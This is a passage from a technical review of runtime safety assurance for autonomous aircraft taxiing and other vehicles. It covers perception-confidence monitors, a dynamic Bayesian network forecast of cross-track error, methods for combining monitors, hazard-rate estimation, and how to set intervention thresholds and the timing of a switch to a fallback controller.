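A novelty monitor is therefore better suited to checking whether the camera is usable in the current conditions, and an error monitor to checking individual images within them. Dario and colleagues recommend using them in that order, after a check that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the system's design range. On the ordinary images, the three monitors together reduced the accepted errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but rejected 41% of the images. Randomly rejecting the same number would have reduced the accepted errors to about 12%. The researchers consider this loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

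## Turning perception confidence into a forecast of aircraft safety

The perception network's confidence figure describes its estimate, but the contingency manager has to act on the state of the aircraft. An estimate of 2.4 m is accurate when the aircraft has drifted to 2.5 m from the centreline, but the aircraft has already violated the 2 m property. If the network briefly estimates 0.8 m while the aircraft is on the centreline, the error is eight times as large but does little harm. In a landing, the corner check of Valentin and colleagues could accept every image of an approach that is much too low, because it tests only whether the corners fit a runway of known size.

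How long an error lasts also matters. The controller steers until the estimated cross-track error is zero, so a constant error of 0.8 m makes the aircraft settle 0.8 m to one side, and one of 2.5 m makes it settle outside the limit even though the estimate is zero. The Gaussian-process method of Asaadi and colleagues treats each image separately, so it cannot represent how a persistent error moves the aircraft over time. Their 2020 paper models the whole taxiing system over time.

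### A probabilistic model of the taxiing aircraft

The 2020 model is a dynamic Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing direct influences and probability tables giving their strength. A dynamic one repeats the diagram at successive moments and adds arrows from each moment to the next. Asaadi and colleagues divided the values of most quantities into intervals, partly to limit computation.

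| Quantity | Values in the model | Observed in operation |
|---|---|---|
| True cross-track error | 9 intervals, with boundaries 0.28, 0.85, 1.43 and 2 m either side of the centreline | No |
| Network's estimate of cross-track error | 6 intervals, with boundaries at 0, 1 and 2 m on either side | Yes |
| Network's estimate of heading error | 3 intervals, with boundaries at 3 degrees either way | Yes |
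| Novelty detector's output | Unusual or not | Yes |
| Camera image | Pixel values between 0 and 1 | Yes |

Five arrows lead to the true cross-track error. One comes from the error's previous value, because the aircraft has inertia. Two come from the network's previous estimates, because the controller uses them to steer. The last two come from the current image and the novelty detector's current output.

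In this arrangement, the network's estimates help predict what the controller will do, while a separate method extracts evidence about the aircraft's current position from the image. If a shadow causes errors in the network's estimates, the separate method may still indicate the true position, unless the shadow causes errors there too.

The researchers saw no novelty detector in the taxiing system they received. They added one to the model because they had previously found the network vulnerable to unusual images. When the detector flags an image, the model does not treat that image as reliable evidence of the aircraft's position.

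Engineers have long used Kalman filters, a special case of dynamic Bayesian networks, to track a vehicle's state from imperfect sensors. These filters assume that sensor errors are normally distributed around zero with the same uncertainty for every reading, but the taxiing model lets the uncertainty change with each image.

### Where the probabilities come from

The movement table gives the probability of each next position for every combination of previous position, estimated cross-track error and estimated heading error. It has 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 rows of nine probabilities each. Asaadi and colleagues first assumed that all nine next positions were equally likely, then updated the probabilities using movements recorded in simulator runs.

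A combination that never occurs in the data keeps equal probabilities for all nine intervals. The researchers consider this uniform distribution an advantage for unfamiliar observations. But seven of the intervals lie within 2 m of the centreline, so the distribution puts 78% of the probability inside the limit and 22% outside. The researchers treat the property as lost only when the probability of being outside reaches 30%, so the property would count as sufficiently assured even with no information about the aircraft's position.

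The Gaussian process required too much computation for the image evidence, so the researchers replaced it with 280 decision trees. Each tree uses a series of simple tests to sort images into final groups, each containing at least 10 training images. The positions of the training images in a group give the probabilities for a new image sorted into it. Combining many trees gives a more accurate result than using any single one.

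The training data came from runs of a commercial flight simulator in clear and overcast weather between 7:30 am and 2 pm, with several steering controllers and several versions of the perception network. The researchers used about 37,000 images, each paired with the true cross-track error. The images came from the same simulated conditions as the perception networks' training images but were separate from them.

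### One update by hand

This example of the calculation uses three positions: "near" (within 1 m of the centreline), "offset" (between 1 and 2 m) and "outside" (beyond 2 m). All the numbers are invented, and the movement rows apply to one particular pair of network estimates.

| | Near | Offset | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the previous moment | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Next position, starting near | 80% | 20% | 0% |
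| Next position, starting offset | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Next position, starting outside | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Decision trees' output for the new image | 10% | 40% | 50% |

1. Predict the new position from the old one. The probability of "outside" is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.14. The same calculation gives 0.54 for "near" and 0.32 for "offset".
2. Multiply each prediction by the trees' output for that position, which gives 0.054, 0.128 and 0.070.
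3. Divide by the total, 0.252, so that the probabilities add up to one again. The results are 21%, 51% and 28%.
4. Add up the probabilities inside the limit. The assurance measure is 72%.

The second step is correct as it stands only if the three positions were equally common in the trees' training images. Otherwise, the trees' output for each position first has to be divided by that position's share of those images.

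If the novelty detector had rejected the image and the model had ignored it, the calculation would have stopped after the first step, with an assurance measure of 86%. Rejecting a strange image therefore does not by itself lower the assurance measure. In this example, if the next image were also unusable, the probability of being outside would rise from 14% to 18%.

### Looking two seconds ahead

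The model forecasts by repeating the first step without new images. In the example, one repetition raises the probability of being outside from 28% to 32%, so a rule with a 30% threshold would trigger on the forecast but not yet on the current probability.

The full model forecasts six steps of 0.33 s, or about two seconds. Asaadi and colleagues based this horizon on how long the aircraft would take to run off the side of the runway after crossing the 2 m limit, given the runway's dimensions and the maximum taxiing speed. At each step, the assurance measure is the total probability of the seven inner intervals. In one test scenario, the model estimated a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was currently within the 2 m limit. The researchers also calculated the measure for a 1.43 m limit, which their industrial partners wanted for integrating the measure into the aircraft.

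The probability that the aircraft will be inside the limit at a future moment differs from the probability that it will stay inside until then. In the example, the aircraft has a 32% probability of being outside at the next step, but a 38% probability of being outside either now or at the next step (28% plus a fifth of 51%). A contingency manager that uses only single-moment forecasts will underestimate the chance of a violation during the two seconds.

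### How the model compared with the network's own estimates

Asaadi and colleagues compared the model with a simple alternative that reports a violation whenever the network's own estimate reaches 2 m. They call a case "positive" when the assurance property holds, so sensitivity is the share of safe cases recognised and specificity is the share of violations caught. The results below, for five test conditions, are converted into violations caught and false alarms.

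| Network's training conditions | Test conditions | Network: violations caught | Network: safe cases flagged | Model: violations caught | Model: safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
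| Clear weather only | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 0% | 99% | 20% |
| Clear weather only | Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2% |

The network trained only in clear weather performed badly as its own monitor. Under cloud at 12:15 pm, it caught 1% of violations and raised no false alarms, because it rarely raised any alarm. The researchers suspect that its estimates were biased in the last two conditions. The result in the clear test is perhaps the more worrying of the two, because the network had trained in that kind of weather.

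The model caught 99% of violations in the overcast test but also flagged a fifth of the safe cases. If the aircraft were outside the limit in 5% of images, about four in five alarms would be false. In clear weather at 11:45 am, the model missed a fifth of violations.

The paper does not report how many violations each test contained, so the perfect scores in the first three rows may be based on many cases or few. It also does not specify whether the model paired with the second network was trained on overcast images that were absent from the network's own training data. If so, some of the model's advantage under cloud came from broader data rather than from modelling the system over time.

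The separate image route is itself a learned perception component. Asaadi and colleagues argue that the model is simple enough for inspection and formal verification. This is plausible for a table of 162 rows but less so for 280 trees that work on pixels. The trees and the perception network were also trained on data from the same simulator, so images from a real camera could mislead both.

The comparison covers only yes-or-no verdicts on whether the aircraft is inside the limit. It does not score the forecasts separately or test calibration. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) focuses on calibrated prediction of this kind for systems controlled from images. Asaadi and colleagues say they are "cautiously optimistic" and that their validation is not exhaustive. They do not report whether aircraft that acted on the measure left the runway less often.

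### Confidence in the assumptions behind a proof

Another approach starts from a mathematical proof that the system is safe under stated assumptions, and estimates during operation whether the assumptions hold. For taxiing, a proof might show that the aircraft stays within 2 m if it starts within 1 m, responds to steering as modelled and never receives an estimate that is more than 0.5 m wrong. Since the aircraft is safe whenever all the assumptions hold,

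Pr(all assumptions hold) ≤ Pr(aircraft is safe)

The left side is a lower bound because an aircraft may stay safe after an assumption fails. For example, an estimate that is off by 0.6 m violates the third assumption but may not bring the aircraft near the limit.

In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues apply this to an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its perception network was too complex to include in the proof, so they assumed that its errors stay within a bound. The Gaussian-process method for the taxiing network estimates the probability that errors stay within such a bound. A confidence estimate for one component can therefore contribute to one for the whole vehicle.

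Requiring every assumption to hold all the time would make the lower bound needlessly low. When the vehicle detects no obstacle, the accuracy of its obstacle distance is irrelevant, but a missed obstacle matters. When it detects one, the accuracy of the distance and the possibility of a false detection both matter. The researchers write this as a logical formula with one set of assumptions for each situation. The printed formula swaps missed and false detections, which contradicts their explanation.

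#### Combining the monitors

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, compare ways of combining two monitors whose outputs, *M*₁ and *M*₂, estimate the probabilities of two assumptions that must both hold. They first calibrate each monitor on recorded data. The main candidates are

product = *M*₁ × *M*₂

weighted average = *w*₁*M*₁ + *w*₂*M*₂

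logistic regression = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*₀ − *w*₁*M*₁ − *w*₂*M*₂))

The weighted average uses weights that add up to one and gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less. Logistic regression learns its weights from data in which both monitors ran together. If the monitors output 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72, while an average with equal weights is 0.85. An average is never below the lower of the two values, so it tends to overstate the probability that both assumptions hold.

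The product is exact if the assumptions are independent and the monitors perfectly calibrated. Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as a conservative simplification unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. But a shared cause can make the estimate either too low or too high, depending on how the formula combines the assumptions. Suppose two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and always fail together. If both must hold, the product gives 81% and the true figure is 90%, so the estimate is conservative. If either is enough, as with two redundant sensors, assuming independence gives 99%, but the true figure is still 90%.

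The average gap between the combined figure and the true probability of safety, called its calibration error, is provably at most *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃. Here *e*₁ bounds from above the chance that the system is safe when its behaviour falls outside the model used in the safety proof, *e*₂ does the same for the chance that it is safe when an assumption has failed, and *e*₃ is the error in estimating the assumptions themselves. The figure therefore predicts safety well only if broken assumptions usually lead to failure. If a designer just wants to avoid overstating safety, only *e*₃ matters.

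The tests used two simulated systems. In the first, an underpowered car had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, and the hill was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. In the second, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds, with a 33% chance of a fin getting stuck. The researchers recorded 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the vehicle. In the table, the ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher figure than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Overstatement is the most that the stated probability of safety exceeded the observed frequency in any of ten confidence bands.

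| Confidence figure | Car: ranking score | Car: overstatement | Underwater vehicle: ranking score | Underwater vehicle: overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.70 | 46 points | 0.80 | 32 points |
| Second monitor alone | 0.67 | 44 points | 0.66 | 32 points |
| Product | 0.78 | 18 points | 0.82 | 18 points |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 47 points | 0.81 | 42 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −2 points | 0.83 | 14 points |

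The combined monitors predicted safety better than either monitor alone, although for the underwater vehicle the gain over the first monitor was small. The product still overstated safety by 18 percentage points in its worst band. Recalibrating the monitors to penalise overconfidence worked for the underwater vehicle but not for the car, where one monitor's figures of 90% and above became more overconfident. The researchers suggest using such figures as an early warning, not as the final judgement of safety.

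The method does not require a list of every way a system can fail, but someone must first produce the proof. Ruchkin and colleagues note that dynamic Bayesian networks could serve as individual monitors within their framework, so the method can also use the taxiing model.

### Updating a hazard rate during operation

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna et al., 2021) estimates how often accidents would happen in the current conditions. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool of safety analysis, with threats on the left, the loss of control they can cause in the middle, and the resulting accidents on the right. Barriers along the paths stop one event from leading to the next.

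Their main example is a simulated self-driving car. The threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in its path, and the first barrier is the neural network that drives the car. Control is lost when the car approaches an obstacle too fast, and automatic emergency braking is the remaining barrier before a collision. With the current conditions written as *s*, the rates are

rate of lost control = sum over threats of [threat rate given *s* × (1 − *P*(network succeeds given *s*))]

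rate of collision = rate of lost control × (1 − *P*(braking succeeds given *s*))

Suppose obstacles appear twice a minute, the network handles 90% of them, and emergency braking prevents a collision in 80% of the remaining cases. The collision rate is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 a minute. If a blurred camera reduces the network's success rate to 60%, the collision rate rises fourfold to 0.16 a minute. The probability of at least one collision in *t* minutes at a rate λ is 1 − exp(−λ*t*), so the blur raises the probability of a collision within one minute from about 4% to 15%.

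The researchers learn the success probabilities from simulation. If a condition such as blur occurred in *n* scenes and the barrier failed in *k* of them, they estimate its success as

1 − (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

With 19 failures in 48 blurred scenes, the estimated success rate is 60%. The researchers used 300 simulated scenarios to assess the network's response to other vehicles. A blur detector and an obstruction detector on each of three cameras, plus a novelty detector, gave seven indicators of the conditions. The researchers treated these indicators as independent, which meant they did not have to simulate every combination.

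The formula also assumes that barriers do not fail for a common reason. Heavy rain can weaken both the cameras and the radar that emergency braking depends on. If the system has data on whether it is raining, it can use each barrier's failure probability for that weather. Without that data, the published equations average each barrier's failure probability separately, which ignores the fact that rain makes both more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain, and rain raises the network's failure probability from 10% to 40% and the braking system's from 20% to 50%. With two threats a minute, averaging separately gives 0.175 collisions a minute, but the correct average is 0.22.

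Hartsell and colleagues compared their changing estimate of the collision rate with a constant rate over 608 simulated drives. The changing estimate fitted the recorded collisions better, with a log likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7, even though the researchers had calculated the constant rate from those same collisions. But the improvement made each drive's outcome only about 5% more probable on average. The method also overestimated the risk when it predicted more than one collision a minute.

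Collisions averaged 0.83 a minute, which made the probabilities easy to learn. A system with rare accidents would provide far fewer examples, and the researchers propose steering future simulations towards unusual combinations of conditions. The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but running the monitors that supply its inputs lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds.

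In a preliminary underwater test, the estimated probability of collision rose to 25% when a thruster degraded and fell to 15% after the vehicle redistributed its thrust. The researchers had not yet validated these estimates. The method assumes that present conditions will continue, and the paper leaves forecasts of changing risk to future work.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses autonomous taxiing to connect safety measurements with the risk assessment that an aircraft's approval is based on. It derives safety indicators from that assessment, then uses their measured values to revise it. This could correct a bow-tie diagram whose barriers fail more often than its designers assumed.

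### Planning for every plausible position

Some recent taxiing studies use perception uncertainty to limit what the aircraft may do, without first calculating the probability that it will stay near the centreline. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a network classifies each simulated camera image as one of 15 combinations of sideways position and heading. Conformal prediction turns the network's scores into a set of plausible combinations. A safety shield, which blocks unsafe actions, can then use the whole set instead of only the network's best guess.

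*GUARDIAN* (2026) considers an adversary who makes small changes to the observations of an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. In simulation, these changes can push an unprotected aircraft past its safety limit. The method uses neural-network verification to calculate how far a network's output can move when its input changes within set bounds. It also uses reachability analysis to calculate where the aircraft could go from each state.

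These methods do not need a table of how the aircraft usually moves, so gaps in such a table do not affect them. Their protection depends on the size of the set or bound, which may exclude the true position if it is too small or rule out safe actions if it is too large.

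## Setting the threshold and the timing of an intervention

In the taxiing project, Asaadi and colleagues treated the assurance property as lost once the probability, estimated by their model, that the aircraft was 2 m or more from the centreline reached 30%. They chose this threshold using their industrial partners' judgement and conservative assumptions about how the aircraft behaves, to balance the risk of running off the runway against the nuisance of stopping too often. The command also depended on a simple model of how likely the aircraft was to leave the runway from its current state. They left a more principled method of choosing between commands to future work.

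### What a threshold implies about costs

The assumptions behind a threshold of 30% follow from a standard result in decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that an intervention is needed, *F* the loss caused by an unnecessary intervention, and *L* the loss that a needed intervention prevents, minus the loss that the intervention itself causes.

| | Intervention needed | Intervention not needed | Expected cost |
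|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 0 | *F* | (1 − *p*)*F* |
| Continue | *L* | 0 | *pL* |

Intervening is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, so the threshold is

*p*\* = *F* / (*F* + *L*)

If *p*\* is 0.3, then *L*/*F* is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so the rule implies that a missed violation is only 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. If *L* were 99 times *F*, the aircraft should intervene when the probability of a violation reaches 1%.

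A ratio of 2.3 can be defended only because a violation of the 2 m limit does not always end with the aircraft off the pavement. There is a buffer beyond the limit, the controller may steer the aircraft back, and the contingency manager can still intervene a moment later. Suppose a runway departure is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. The 30% threshold is then right if intervening at once prevents a departure in about one in 430 cases where the aircraft is beyond 2 m.

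Whether the true share is that small depends on why the aircraft strayed. With accurate perception, the controller can correct a deviation caused by a gust of wind, but it will not correct one caused by wrong estimates until the estimates improve. In Fremont and colleagues' simulator tests, the aircraft left the runway in about one in five of the runs that violated the centreline requirement, but those tests used demanding starting positions and had no monitor to intervene. If intervening would have kept the aircraft on the runway in one violation out of five, *L*/*F* would be 200 and the threshold about 0.5%.

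When the taxiing model has no information, it gives a 22% probability that the aircraft is outside the limit, and the 30% rule lets the aircraft continue. By the formula, 22% is the correct threshold for *L*/*F* = 3.5, so continuing is right only if a missed violation is no more than 3.5 times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

One remedy is to set a separate, much lower threshold for the probability of leaving the pavement. Hartsell and colleagues apply a preset threshold directly to the estimated risk of an accident. If the risk exceeds it, a contingency plan starts, such as stopping the car or surfacing the underwater vehicle. The risk estimate then includes the buffer, so the designer doesn't have to allow for it in the threshold.

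### Why most alarms can be false

Even a sensitive monitor produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. In the overcast test, the taxiing model caught 99% of violations and flagged 20% of safe frames. If a monitor with those rates processed 10,000 frames, of which 1% were violations, it would catch 99 of the 100 violations but also flag 1,980 safe frames, so about 95% of its alarms would be false.

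| | Frames | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 99 |
| Safe | 9,900 | 1,980 |

Only 99 of the 2,079 alarms, about 5%, are correct. For at least half to be correct, the monitor could flag no more than 1% of safe frames.

If the probabilities were calibrated for ordinary operation, at least 30% of the frames flagged under the 30% rule would be violations. The share is lower here because calibration depends on how common violations are. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, violations would have to make up at least 8% of frames for 30% of alarms to be correct. Engineers often train and test monitors on simulated runs with many deviations, since runs that stay on the centreline contain few violations to learn from. The resulting probabilities are too high for ordinary operation.

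Bayes' rule can correct the monitor's output when violations are rarer in operation than in training. Suppose violations made up 20% of the training frames and the monitor now outputs 30%. The evidence has raised the odds of a violation from 0.25 to 0.43, a factor of 1.7. If violations make up 1% of frames in operation, the odds before the evidence are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 1.7 gives a probability of 1.7%. The correction requires a reliable estimate of how often violations occur in service, which nobody has for a new aircraft. It also assumes that safe frames and violations each look the same in operation as in training.

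Counting false alarms by frame can exaggerate the nuisance they cause. At the taxiing model's rate of one update every 0.33 s, 10,000 frames cover about 55 minutes. If the false alarms were independent, one would occur about every 1.7 seconds. If they came in unbroken sequences of 50 frames, for example while the aircraft crossed a shadow, there would be about 40 episodes over the same period. An operator needs to know the number of unnecessary stops per taxi run, which the false-alarm rate per frame does not determine.

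### Waiting for more evidence

A persistence rule requires several flagged frames in a row before the aircraft intervenes. The table shows results for the same monitor, assuming its errors are independent from frame to frame. The delay is measured from the first flagged frame.

| Flags required | Safe frames: chance of all being flagged | Violation: chance of all being flagged | Added delay | Distance covered at 10 m/s |
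|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 99% | 0 s | 0 m |
| 3 | 0.8% | 97% | 0.67 s | 6.7 m |
| 5 | 0.03% | 95% | 1.33 s | 13 m |

The benefit is much smaller when errors persist. If a false alarm is followed by another 90% of the time, the chance of three in a row is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 16%. The rule then adds a 0.67 s delay and removes only a fifth of the false alarms. A persistence rule suits brief disturbances such as glare, but it does little against a shadow that stays in view for several seconds.

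Sequential tests use the strength of the evidence as well as the number of flags. In the version devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, the monitor keeps a running score and adds to it, for each new frame,

ln [Pr(observation if violation) / Pr(observation if safe)]

A flag from this monitor adds ln(0.99/0.20) = 1.6 to the score, and an unflagged frame subtracts 4.4. For a false-alarm probability of 0.1% and a miss probability of 1%, the test reports a violation when the score reaches 6.9, which takes five flags in a row. If the monitor also supplies graded evidence, two images that are each 50 times as likely during a violation as otherwise add 7.8, enough to pass the threshold in one update interval. Since a violation can begin at any time, monitors that run continuously usually reset negative scores to zero so that a long safe period doesn't build up a large negative score and delay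 the next detection.

These tests also assume that errors are independent. The taxiing model already uses evidence from earlier moments, so adding a persistence rule to its output makes the aircraft wait twice for much the same evidence.

Hysteresis sets one threshold for starting an intervention and a lower one for ending it. Suppose successive probabilities are 28%, 32%, 29%, 31% and 28%. With a single threshold of 30%, the aircraft would start and end an intervention twice. If it started at 30% and ended only below 10%, it would intervene once. Hysteresis prolongs each intervention, including unnecessary ones, but does not delay the start.

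*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a taxiing system with two perception networks and a fallback. The system must not switch back and forth between these options, and a switch must not cause a jolt that could damage the aircraft. The system phases out the old command gradually, which adds to the total delay. The switching rules are written in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that hold over time, and a monitor checks and enforces them during operation.

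An aircraft can use different evidence to decide when to resume than it used to decide when to intervene. In Cofer's taxiing design, a monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. The aircraft uses this check to recover from a temporary intervention, so it does not resume merely because the estimated position looks normal again.

### How much time the aircraft has

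The aircraft can wait for evidence only if it still has room to stop. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that it taxis at 10 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and keeps a heading error of 3 degrees while braking. It stops in 5 s, covers 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 m and drifts 25 × sin 3° = 1.3 m sideways. At 5 m/s, it stops in 2.5 s and 6.25 m, and drifts 0.33 m, a quarter as far.

To find the latest moment for the decision, let *T* be the time until the aircraft would cross a limit at its present speed *v* and heading. Let τ be the total delay before the brakes take effect, including processing and any persistence rule, and *a* the braking deceleration. The aircraft has a distance *vT* left before the limit. It uses *v*τ before braking and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so it can stop in time only if

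*T* ≥ τ + *v*/(2*a*)

The heading determines how soon the aircraft reaches the limit, but not how much time it needs. With a delay of 1 s, it needs 3.5 s at 10 m/s and 2.25 s at 5 m/s. The next table converts these times into the aircraft's distance from the centreline at the last possible decision, for a heading error of 3 degrees. It assumes that the aircraft runs out of pavement when its nose wheel is 8 m from the centreline.

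| Speed | Time needed | Last decision to stay within 2 m | Last decision to stay on the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 3.5 s | 0.2 m | 6.2 m |
| 5 m/s | 2.25 s | 1.4 m | 7.4 m |

At 10 m/s, braking can keep the aircraft within 2 m only if the decision to brake is made when the aircraft is almost on the centreline, which would mean stopping for trivial deviations. The 2 m limit works better as a warning line. From there, at 3 degrees, the aircraft takes about 8 s to reach the last point from which it can stop on the pavement, which is ample time to confirm an alarm. At 15 degrees, it moves sideways at 2.6 m/s and covers 9 m in the 3.5 s it needs. Even a decision on the centreline would be too late, so braking would have to be combined with steering. A single probability threshold for all speeds and headings will be too cautious in some cases and too late in others.

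The model of Asaadi and colleagues forecasts two seconds ahead. An aircraft that crosses the 2 m limit would leave the runway about two seconds later. By the same formula, with the invented braking and a 1 s delay, an aircraft that reacts only at the crossing can stop in time from 4 m/s or less. If it acts on a correct forecast two seconds before the crossing, it has about four seconds and can stop from up to 12 m/s. In Denney and Pai's taxiing scenario, the aircraft moves at 25 knots (about 12.9 m/s) on a wet runway, so even that warning would come slightly too late.

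Wet pavement also reduces *a*. If braking falls to 1 m/s², the time needed at 10 m/s rises from 3.5 to 6 s. Always planning for the worst braking is safe but makes the aircraft slow. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) describes this problem for an air taxi that must be able to break off its descent and hover before it hits an obstacle. To avoid descending too slowly, the system plans with the lowest deceleration in a sliding window of recent values instead of a fixed worst case. This works while conditions change slowly, but on a runway, measurements from a dry stretch would overestimate the braking available on a wet stretch ahead.

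The fallback also needs enough control authority to correct the deviation it inherits. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a learned controller gives way to a simpler one whose correction is proportional to the deviation. Beyond a certain deviation, the simpler controller would demand more than the actuator can deliver. That point is

maximum actuator command / correction per unit of deviation

The system predicts the deviation one step ahead and switches if the prediction exceeds a threshold, which is set below the deviation at which the steering reaches its limit. For example, if a hypothetical controller turns the nose wheel 10 degrees for each metre of error and the wheel can turn at most 30 degrees, the threshold has to be below 3 m.

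### Learning when to switch

The cost formula covers a single decision, but the contingency manager decides again at every update. Waiting does little harm and brings more evidence when the deadline is far off, but close to the deadline it removes the option of stopping in time. A Markov decision process models this sequence of decisions using states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. Its solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state to maximise the expected total reward.

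*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies this method to a simulated six-rotor drone that follows a planned route inside a box-shaped permitted area. The fallback turns off the rotors and opens a parachute, which ends the flight. At each step the policy either continues the flight or deploys the parachute. The reward is 0 while the drone stays inside the box, −α for deploying the parachute, and −1 for leaving the box.

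The number α sets the balance between safety and completed missions. If the parachute always kept the drone inside the box, the penalty would be α for deploying and *p* on average for continuing, so the best threshold for a single decision would be α. This matches the earlier formula, with *F* = α and *L* = 1 − α.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, here by estimating the long-term value of each action in each state. The researchers used a weighted sum of nine quantities for this estimate because a deep neural network would be hard to verify. The quantities were the drone's distance to the edge of the box and its speed (each in three directions), the wind speed (in two), and whether the parachute was already open.

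Training was difficult because deploying the parachute, the fallback, is irreversible. Reinforcement learning usually involves occasional random actions, and a flight has hundreds or thousands of steps. If 1% of the actions in a 1,000-step flight are random and half of those deploy the parachute, the chance of completing the flight is under 1%. At first, the policy deployed the parachute in every flight. The researchers solved this by starting from flights controlled by a hand-written rule, which deployed the parachute whenever the drone came within a distance δ of the edge.

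That rule was also the baseline in the tests. Random winds pushed the unprotected drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights. The researchers varied α and δ and plotted how often each policy deployed the parachute against how often the drone stayed inside the box. The learned policy gave the better trade-off throughout.

The baseline ignores speed and wind, so it treats a drone hovering near the edge the same as one flying towards it. Part of the gain may therefore come from the added speed and wind data rather than from the learning. A hand-written rule based on the time until the drone reaches the edge would have been a stronger baseline. The tests also covered only one simple route, and the learned weights might do worse on routes that approach the box from other sides. Whether the drone is heading towards the nearest edge depends on the product of its velocity and the direction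 to that edge, which a weighted sum of the two cannot represent.

### Look-ahead and recoverable states

Many switching rules predict where the untrusted controller will take the aircraft and switch if the prediction includes an unsafe state. Some simulate a few possible trajectories. Others use reachability analysis to enclose all possible trajectories, including those that result from uncertainty about the current state.

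*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that checking only whether the next state is safe can fail, because the fallback may already be unable to prevent a violation from that state. No fixed look-ahead solves this in general, because the path from that state to the violation can be longer than the look-ahead. In the braking example, a long enough look-ahead does exist because the aircraft comes to rest.

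The standard remedy is to use a recoverable set, which is a set of safe states from which the fallback always keeps the system within the set. The system stays safe if the untrusted controller may act only when the next state is in the set. Calculating the set can be difficult and usually requires a model of the vehicle.

Miller and colleagues object that this rule is sometimes stricter than necessary. Suppose an aircraft is steering back towards the centreline along a curve, and braking in a straight line would take it past the limit. The rule forbids the manoeuvre even if the steering function would complete it safely. They therefore search for the switching policy that uses the untrusted controller most while remaining safe. Their method gives a reward for each step under the untrusted controller and a penalty for reaching an unsafe state:

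penalty = −*r* / (γ*ⁿ*(1 − γ))

Here *r* is the largest reward for one step, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and *n* is the number of states. No run can earn more than *r*/(1 − γ) in total. Dividing by γ*ⁿ* keeps the penalty larger than that total even when a late violation is discounted. If the best policy under these rewards has a total of zero or more, it is provably safe and uses the untrusted controller as much as safety allows.

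In the experiments, the researchers replaced *n* with the maximum number of steps in a run. With γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500 times the reward for one step. They tested the method on simulated vehicles that follow a leader without colliding with it. The table gives the share of time under the untrusted controller, averaged over 100 runs with varied parameters.

| Scenario | Learned switching | Reachability |
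|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65% | 20% |
| Vehicle in a plane | 57% | 7% |
| Vehicle in a plane, with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 89% | 48% |
| Four followers, with an obstacle | 47% | 54% |

Neither method had a collision in these runs, but with no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. In separate tests, simulation-based switching violated the safety requirement in two of three cruise-control cases, reachability-based switching in one, and the learned policy in none. The reachability failure is surprising because that method used a recoverable set in cruise control, which should have prevented a violation if the run began inside the set and the model was accurate.

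The learned policy was also faster in the larger scenarios. With four followers, it took 6 milliseconds to produce a decision, while reachability took 876. At 10 m/s, an aircraft would travel almost 9 m during the slower calculation, which would use up part of the available time.

The proof applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. Training did not find it in the two scenarios where reachability made more use of the untrusted controller than the trained policy did. The researchers selected the trained policies, which were neural networks with between about 530,000 and 2.1 million parameters, from those that had been safe in simulation.

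The search for an optimal policy also assumes that the untrusted controller will behave in operation as it did in training. Without that assumption, it is not reasonable to let the aircraft enter a state from which the fallback could not save it. A perception network may behave differently when it encounters an unfamiliar shadow, so the stricter rule is worth its drawbacks for learned perception. Neither learned-switching study tested camera-based estimates or a confidence figure in their place, although a taxiing aircraft would have to decide using these.

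### Simple rules and learned ones

Engineers can inspect a rule such as "brake if the time to the pavement edge is less than τ + *v*/(2*a*)" line by line and test each input. A switching network with half a million parameters raises the same difficulties as the perception network, even though it is meant to help make that network acceptable. Cofer's project instead generated the contingency manager's logic from formal specifications, with a proof that the logic meets them. Such a proof does not show that the thresholds in the specifications are good.

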